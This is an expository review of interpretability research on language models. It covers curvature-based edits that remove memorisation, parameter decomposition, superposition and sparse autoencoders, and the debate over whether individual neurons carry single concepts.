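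Merullo and colleagues accept that low-curvature weights might contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms instead of memorised sums. For example, if a model adds by representing numbers on circles and a line, the method could work for every pair of numbers and still be useless for most text. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, explains the loss of arithmetic by comparing the model to a person who relies on memorised multiplication tables. The results of the edit don't support either explanation over the other.

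The choice of layers matters too. Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations and settled on layers 23 to 25 using passages they already knew the model had memorised, so the method needed some labelled examples. The order of tasks describes only what these three layers contribute. Arithmetic or logic might depend on different kinds of weights in other layers.

SVD suppressed recitation about as well as K-FAC in the 7B model, without measuring curvature. The largest parts of a matrix may line up with the directions of high curvature, but the researchers didn't test this directly. K-FAC did better in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, where 27.7% of quotations survived it, compared with 39.6% for SVD. It also recovered more of the correct labels in the image classifier. Curvature therefore seems to be a useful guide to the weights used for recitation, but not the only one.

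### The same test in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea independently. They used networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's Fisher information exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the training set of a small image classifier. In the first layer, keeping only the top 45 directions left accuracy on real images near its maximum, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had learned for them. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off removed the memorized labels while preserving accuracy on real images.

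A second classifier was trained on real images, 10% of which had wrong labels. In one of the later layers, the result now depended on the data used to measure curvature. Using only correctly labelled images gave a clear separation, but including the wrongly labelled ones made it much weaker. The method is therefore less useful, because it works best when the user already knows which examples the network memorised.

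The explanation about averages also fitted one classifier better than the other. As expected, real images contributed mostly to the high-curvature directions and noise images to the low-curvature ones. But wrongly labelled images made up the same proportion of the contributions at both ends of the curvature scale.

Bernstein and colleagues also worked out why the edit can delete useful information. In their simplified linear model, d features carry no information about the answer and have a variance of 1. The network learns from n examples and has r informative features. An informative feature can stand out from the others only if its variance is above

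1 + √(d / (n − r)).

With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A feature with a variance of 1.2 carries information but falls below the threshold, so it mixes with the noise, and deleting the low-variance components removes some of both. This could explain why OLMo lost its ability to recall chief executives, though Bernstein and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently.

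Their most encouraging result comes from small transformers that had to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. With long training, the transformers got better at the rules they had seen and worse at new ones. Deleting low-curvature parts of a middle MLP recovered about half of the performance they had lost on new rules. The same edit to that block's attention layer made them worse. Here the edit clearly separates memorised solutions from a general method, because the researchers knew which rules were new.

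### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a similar division in activations. They took the residual-stream vector at the last token of each question, just before the model began to answer, and calculated

r = average over reasoning questions − average over memory questions.

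They report that steering four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along r improved performance on reasoning tasks.

GPT-4o had scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). A question's position along r correlated with its score at 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Some correlation is expected, because the same scores decided which questions went into which average. Still, r separated reasoning questions from memory questions across several subjects and languages, and programming problems, which plausibly need both abilities, fell near the boundary. But many of the reasoning questions asked for calculations and many of the memory questions asked for facts, so r could partly encode whether a question needs a calculation.

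Hong and colleagues used the mathematics test GSM8K as a standard example of reasoning, but Merullo and colleagues found that it was among the tests most dependent on the weights they associate with memorisation. Both teams studied OLMo-2 7B. The two results can both be right, because a model could recognise that a word problem calls for reasoning and then do the sums with narrowly used weights, as it seems to have done in the sheep example. In that case, the direction distinguishes questions by what they call for, not by whether the model reasons or recalls when it answers.

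### Taking the weights apart

K-FAC gives each component one score for the whole collection of texts. A later method from Goodfire judges components separately for every token. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call it adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. It splits each weight matrix into many rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, like the one that ROME adds. An optimiser adjusts them to meet four requirements:

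- Together with a small correction, they add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Removing the unneeded ones, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs for each token. A subcomponent that the model uses on only a few texts can therefore count as essential for those texts, which isn't possible with K-FAC's average.

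The third requirement is the strictest. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), checked random combinations, and VPD also searches for the combination that does the most damage. Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token.

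One example shows why the search for the worst case matters. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 58.6%. With only six subcomponents on, the probability rose to 89.5%. These six formed two paths, one carrying information about gender from "princess" and the other making a pronoun more likely after "lost". When the researchers partly restored the other subcomponents in the most damaging way they could find, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. A set of 150 subcomponents still gave 44.3% under the same kind of test. The six could produce "her" only when nothing else competed with them, whereas the full model also has to suppress other words. Like the 13-head version of GPT-2's name circuit, they reproduced the behaviour but did not fully explain it.

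VPD's decomposition is still incomplete. When the model ran on only the subcomponents rated as needed, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also found some that drastically changed the model's output, although Braun and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search would be desirable.

The researchers also edited the model by changing a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of an emoticon, such as a colon. They made its output favour the letter "o", so the model turned emoticons into surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects than this edit. They say they picked a favourable case, because the model had several subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

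The method may have most difficulty with the general machinery that K-FAC ranks highest. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a member of the team said the method would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Curvature may not help much in separating them. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* tested ways to group subcomponents into larger mechanisms, using a network whose mechanisms were known. Grouping subcomponents that were active at the same time worked better than using Fisher information, which Mayner had predicted would be the best guide.

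## Whether single weights and neurons carry single concepts

K-FAC and VPD both rearrange a network's weights into new components before anyone interprets them. Researchers could skip that step if single weights and neurons already had recognisable functions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Changing a single weight can make the skull wink in one network but just garbles the picture in the other.

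### One skull, two networks

Each network draws its picture one pixel at a time. It receives the pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can map any neuron's activation the same way, by colouring each pixel according to its value there.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures with no set target. Visitors saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked. The site then randomly altered or combined the networks that generated them, sometimes adding a neuron or a connection. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull.

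For the second network, Kumar and colleagues took a standard layered network that can compute exactly what the first one computes. They gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and its output looks identical. The evolved network is symmetrical from its early layers on, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has 12 layers of irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the output.

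They then swept single weights, varying one weight over a range while holding the others fixed and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth. In an evolved apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeping a weight in the trained copies almost always breaks the symmetry and distorts the picture.

Two much smaller networks illustrate part of the difference. Let a pixel's brightness depend only on its horizontal position x, with the centre at 0:

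Network A: brightness = w·|x|
Network B: brightness = w₁·max(x, 0) + w₂·max(−x, 0)

With every weight at 1, Networks A and B produce the same picture. Doubling w in Network A brightens both sides equally. Doubling w₁ in Network B raises the pixel at x = 0.5 from 0.5 to 1 but leaves the one at x = −0.5 unchanged, because Network B stores the same pattern twice, once for each side.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled when things that ought to be independent affect each other. In the network trained to draw an apple, for example, changing one weight often changes the stem, the body and the colour together. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". Ideally, a network would represent each concept once and keep it separate from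 the others.

Kumar and colleagues say they chose the sweeps in the paper to show each network at its best while still being typical, and they released the full set. They judged the results by eye. A more serious worry is that the trained network might be well organised along directions that don't line up with single weights. To check, they changed random columns of the weight matrices in random directions, which amounts to sweeping one weight of a randomly rotated network. The evolved network's skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its structure.

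### Does this apply to large models?

The comparison covers three pictures, and gradient descent may not be the cause of the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which an evolutionary algorithm that had to match a Picbreeder picture also produced bloated networks, so having a fixed target may matter more than the method of reaching it. The architecture matters too. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised picture networks, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

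Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get better organisation out of gradient descent directly. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull study. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations through a narrow bottleneck, and penalised the first network for activations that compressed badly:

total loss = task loss + λ × compression error.

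A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular neurons, which is close to what the penalty is designed to produce. A test on a transformer that learned division modulo 97 is more informative. With the penalty, the transformer generalised to new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps that a comparison network needed.

A network that learns to draw a single skull gains nothing from computing both halves of the picture the same way, but a language model encounters addition in thousands of settings and could save a lot of capacity by adding the same way in all of them. The network that learned to add modulo 113 was trained by gradient descent, and it did find one regular method, based on rotation, for all its sums.

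Kumar and colleagues give some evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 every time instead of 9. GPT-4 got both right. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether GPT-4 has a single method for adding or just separate methods that cover more cases, and correct answers can't settle this. It would help to ablate the neurons that matter for adding pencils and see whether the model also loses the ability to add chickens, but they ran no such experiment.

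### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Interpretability researchers have long worried about polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small networks. A layer with only two activations can encode three concepts along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart.

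1. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring them along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If later layers ignore negative values, they get the right answer.
2. If the first two are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both concepts come through at half strength.
3. If all three are present, the activations add up to zero and nothing comes through.

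The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, as with Korean text and HTTP requests, but neither activation can be interpreted by itself.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. The small network that mixed two inputs through a 20-degree rotation had polysemantic neurons even though it had no more concepts than neurons.

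If superposition is the cause, researchers need to recover the concepts' directions, and sparse autoencoders try to do that. An autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)
x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Each number in f measures how active one learned feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The vectors d are the features' directions, and there are usually several times as many features as numbers in x. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most of f at zero, so the researcher has a short list of active features to interpret for each token.

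The reconstruction is never exact. If x is (3, 1) and x̂ is (2.8, 0.7), the leftover (0.2, 0.3) has no interpretation, and researchers must either drop it, which changes the model's behaviour, or keep it as an unexplained term. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems. Features can split into narrower ones, and one feature can absorb part of another's role, so a feature for capital cities might not activate on Paris because a separate Paris feature does instead. On practical tasks, methods trained with labelled examples often beat sparse autoencoders. It isn't clear that sparse autoencoders are useful enough to justify the added complexity and the information they lose.

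### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether the machinery was needed at all. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences much like the one about the keys and the cabinet, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence had a partner in which the verb's subject changed from plural to singular or the other way round. They scored each neuron by

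(activation on the original − activation on the partner) × slope,

where the slope is the estimated effect of the neuron's activation on the difference between the two verbs' logits. A neuron with an activation of 2 on the original and 0.5 on the partner, and a slope of 0.1, scores 0.15.

Researchers kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They also ablated only the selected neurons to see whether the preference for the right verb disappeared. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed to be about as large.

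Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers used the MLP's output vector instead of the neuron activations that produce it. Circuits built from the output's coordinates were about 100 times larger than those built from neuron activations. This makes sense because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes matter to its computation, while the axes of the output vector are arbitrary.

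Both results come from ablation, so they concern what the model uses. The two tests are easier to pass than the completeness test that GPT-2's name circuit failed.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by some factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of 50 such questions.

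The neuron descriptions are less trustworthy than the steering results. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. The researchers chose the steering factor separately for each group, so each group had several chances to produce the expected effect, but that effect does not depend on the descriptions being correct.

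### "Already clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

The word "pole" comes from how neurons work in most current language models. Each one compares the incoming vector x with two learned patterns, a gate g and a second pattern u:

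activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g·x is 2 and u·x is −1.5, the activation is about 1.76 × −1.5 = −2.6, so the neuron adds −2.6 times its output vector to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations change the residual stream in opposite directions, so Cammarata counts them as separate poles.

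He also disputes the old evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a good argument, because even if researchers can decode a pattern, the network doesn't use it unless something later reads it. He blames the architecture of that model, InceptionV1, for much of what remains hard to interpret, and reports that with some ordinary improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. Architecture would also explain why *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet, another old image classifier, less well than the main directions in which its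 activations vary.

When a neuron still seems to have several functions, Cammarata thinks it usually started with one and expanded into related ones. His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would call it polysemantic.

His percentages depend, as he says, on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. I don't think there is a fact of the matter about whether that is one job or three, so 90% is a rough impression rather than a measurement.

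### What the ablations add

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give a better reason to ignore weak activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

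So the model barely needs those activations to predict ordinary text. But the average could hide much larger losses on a few texts, like those the curvature edits caused on obscure facts and arithmetic. The ablation also doesn't measure how many concepts the remaining 7.8% carry, so a neuron that responded strongly to both Korean and HTTP requests would still pass this test.

To answer that question, Tigges and colleagues rely on descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on the neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description can pass without being right. For a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, "mentions ships" would separate most of the activating passages from random ones.

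Another of their tests links the descriptions to the model's behaviour. They ablated a neuron, used its description to predict its original activation at each token, and inserted the predictions in place of the missing activations. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage they estimated was repairable, which shouldn't be possible with a vague description. This result is the best evidence so far that short descriptions capture what neurons do, though it covers only strong activations in one model.

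In an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens among other tools. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't measure the same thing as Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could respond to several unrelated kinds of text and still add only one concept each time. For example, one neuron adds "John" both in text about the password cracker and in text about the apostle.

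Shone and Dunlap also intervened by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This removes one of the old reasons for distrusting neurons, that each layer might have its own code.

### More neurons per token

The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) studies 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and counts how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs more of them per token.

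| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8% figure also excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't ablate at all. If the shared expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12%, which is still well above 7.8%.

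In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the router explains much of how selective the neurons look. An expert's neurons seem to respond to few kinds of token partly because the router sends the expert few kinds of token. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study didn't check this in Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

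A bigger model may simply represent more about each token, so these results don't show that its neurons mix concepts. If 286,000 neurons each had one clear role, they would still be clean in Cammarata's sense. The study didn't label any neurons, so it can't be used to test his 90% figure. It does weaken the case for ignoring weak activations. If the largest Gemma needs 21.5% of its neurons on a typical token, then the average neuron is needed on about a fifth of all tokens. Tigges and colleagues say that neurons in their model have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. A description that fits only those extremes would leave out much of what Gemma's neurons do.

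### From a readable neuron to an explained behaviour

Even if nearly every neuron has one job, superposition could still exist elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. She also notes that VPD found fewer active subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. On this view both camps are partly right, and the vectors that carry information between readable neurons would still be hard to read.

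This also makes the weights hard to interpret. One neuron's effect on a later one depends on how closely its output vector aligns with the pattern that activates the later one. Because so many neurons share the residual stream, some will align by accident. If the output vector is (1, 0) and the pattern is (0.6, 0.8), the connection has a strength of 0.6, even if the two neurons are never active on the same text. A strong connection between two interpretable neurons may therefore look like a step in a computation without being one, and one has to remove it to find out. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use the term "interference weights" for connections that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. They also still describe neurons as polysemantic, so Anthropic's researchers don't all agree on whether single neurons carry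 single concepts.

The number of parts is another problem. Choosing between "have" and "has" is a very simple language task, but when Arora and colleagues looked for the connections behind verb agreement as well as the neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% of the original logit difference. The Dallas question involved 257 neurons, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit is still too big for a person to interpret easily.

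Neurons that each carry one concept would be evidence against entanglement, but they wouldn't settle the question about the skull either. A network could have one readable neuron for counting bricks and another for counting apples, and its concept of counting would still be fractured. Sheppard and colleagues complain that interpretability research mostly describes representations without asking whether they are good, and here the complaint seems fair. Finding the fracture would take an experiment across tasks, such as ablating the brick-counting neuron and testing whether the network can still count apples.

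Neurons may be useful even before anyone settles whether single neurons carry single concepts. In their companion study on safety, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods and required no training.
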